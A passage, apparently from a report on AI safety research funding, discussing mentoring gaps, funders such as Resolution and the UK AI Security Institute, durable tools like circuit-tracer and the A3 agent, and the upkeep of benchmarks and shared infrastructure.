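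New researchers need training to become experienced, and some of the large funders do little to help. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and worries that recruiting potential mentors may leave those people with fewer opportunities. The Alignment Project can pay doctoral students who work on its projects, but the UK AI Security Institute excluded training costs because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Company fellowships fill part of this gap.

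The shortage affects funders too. Some of Resolution's founders came from the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, and their departure may help explain why the institute did not open a second round.

AI agents that cost $4 an hour may soon compete with fellows who have learned only how to run standard training experiments. Fellows who can recognise a bad benchmark or a misleading result will probably be useful for longer, including for checking the agents' work.

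Shared tools such as circuit-tracer can also remain useful longer than the papers that introduced them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also from the Fellows Program, introduced an open-source agent that finds ways to reduce safety failures through fine-tuning. A researcher who distrusts the original results can still use the software on a newer model.

But tools need maintenance, and benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Chen and colleagues rejected any benchmark on which the model they wanted to fix already scored 90 percent or more, because that left too little room for improvement. If funders pay only for new papers, someone else has to write harder benchmark questions. Resolution plans to give some of its grant to the shared infrastructure it depends on.
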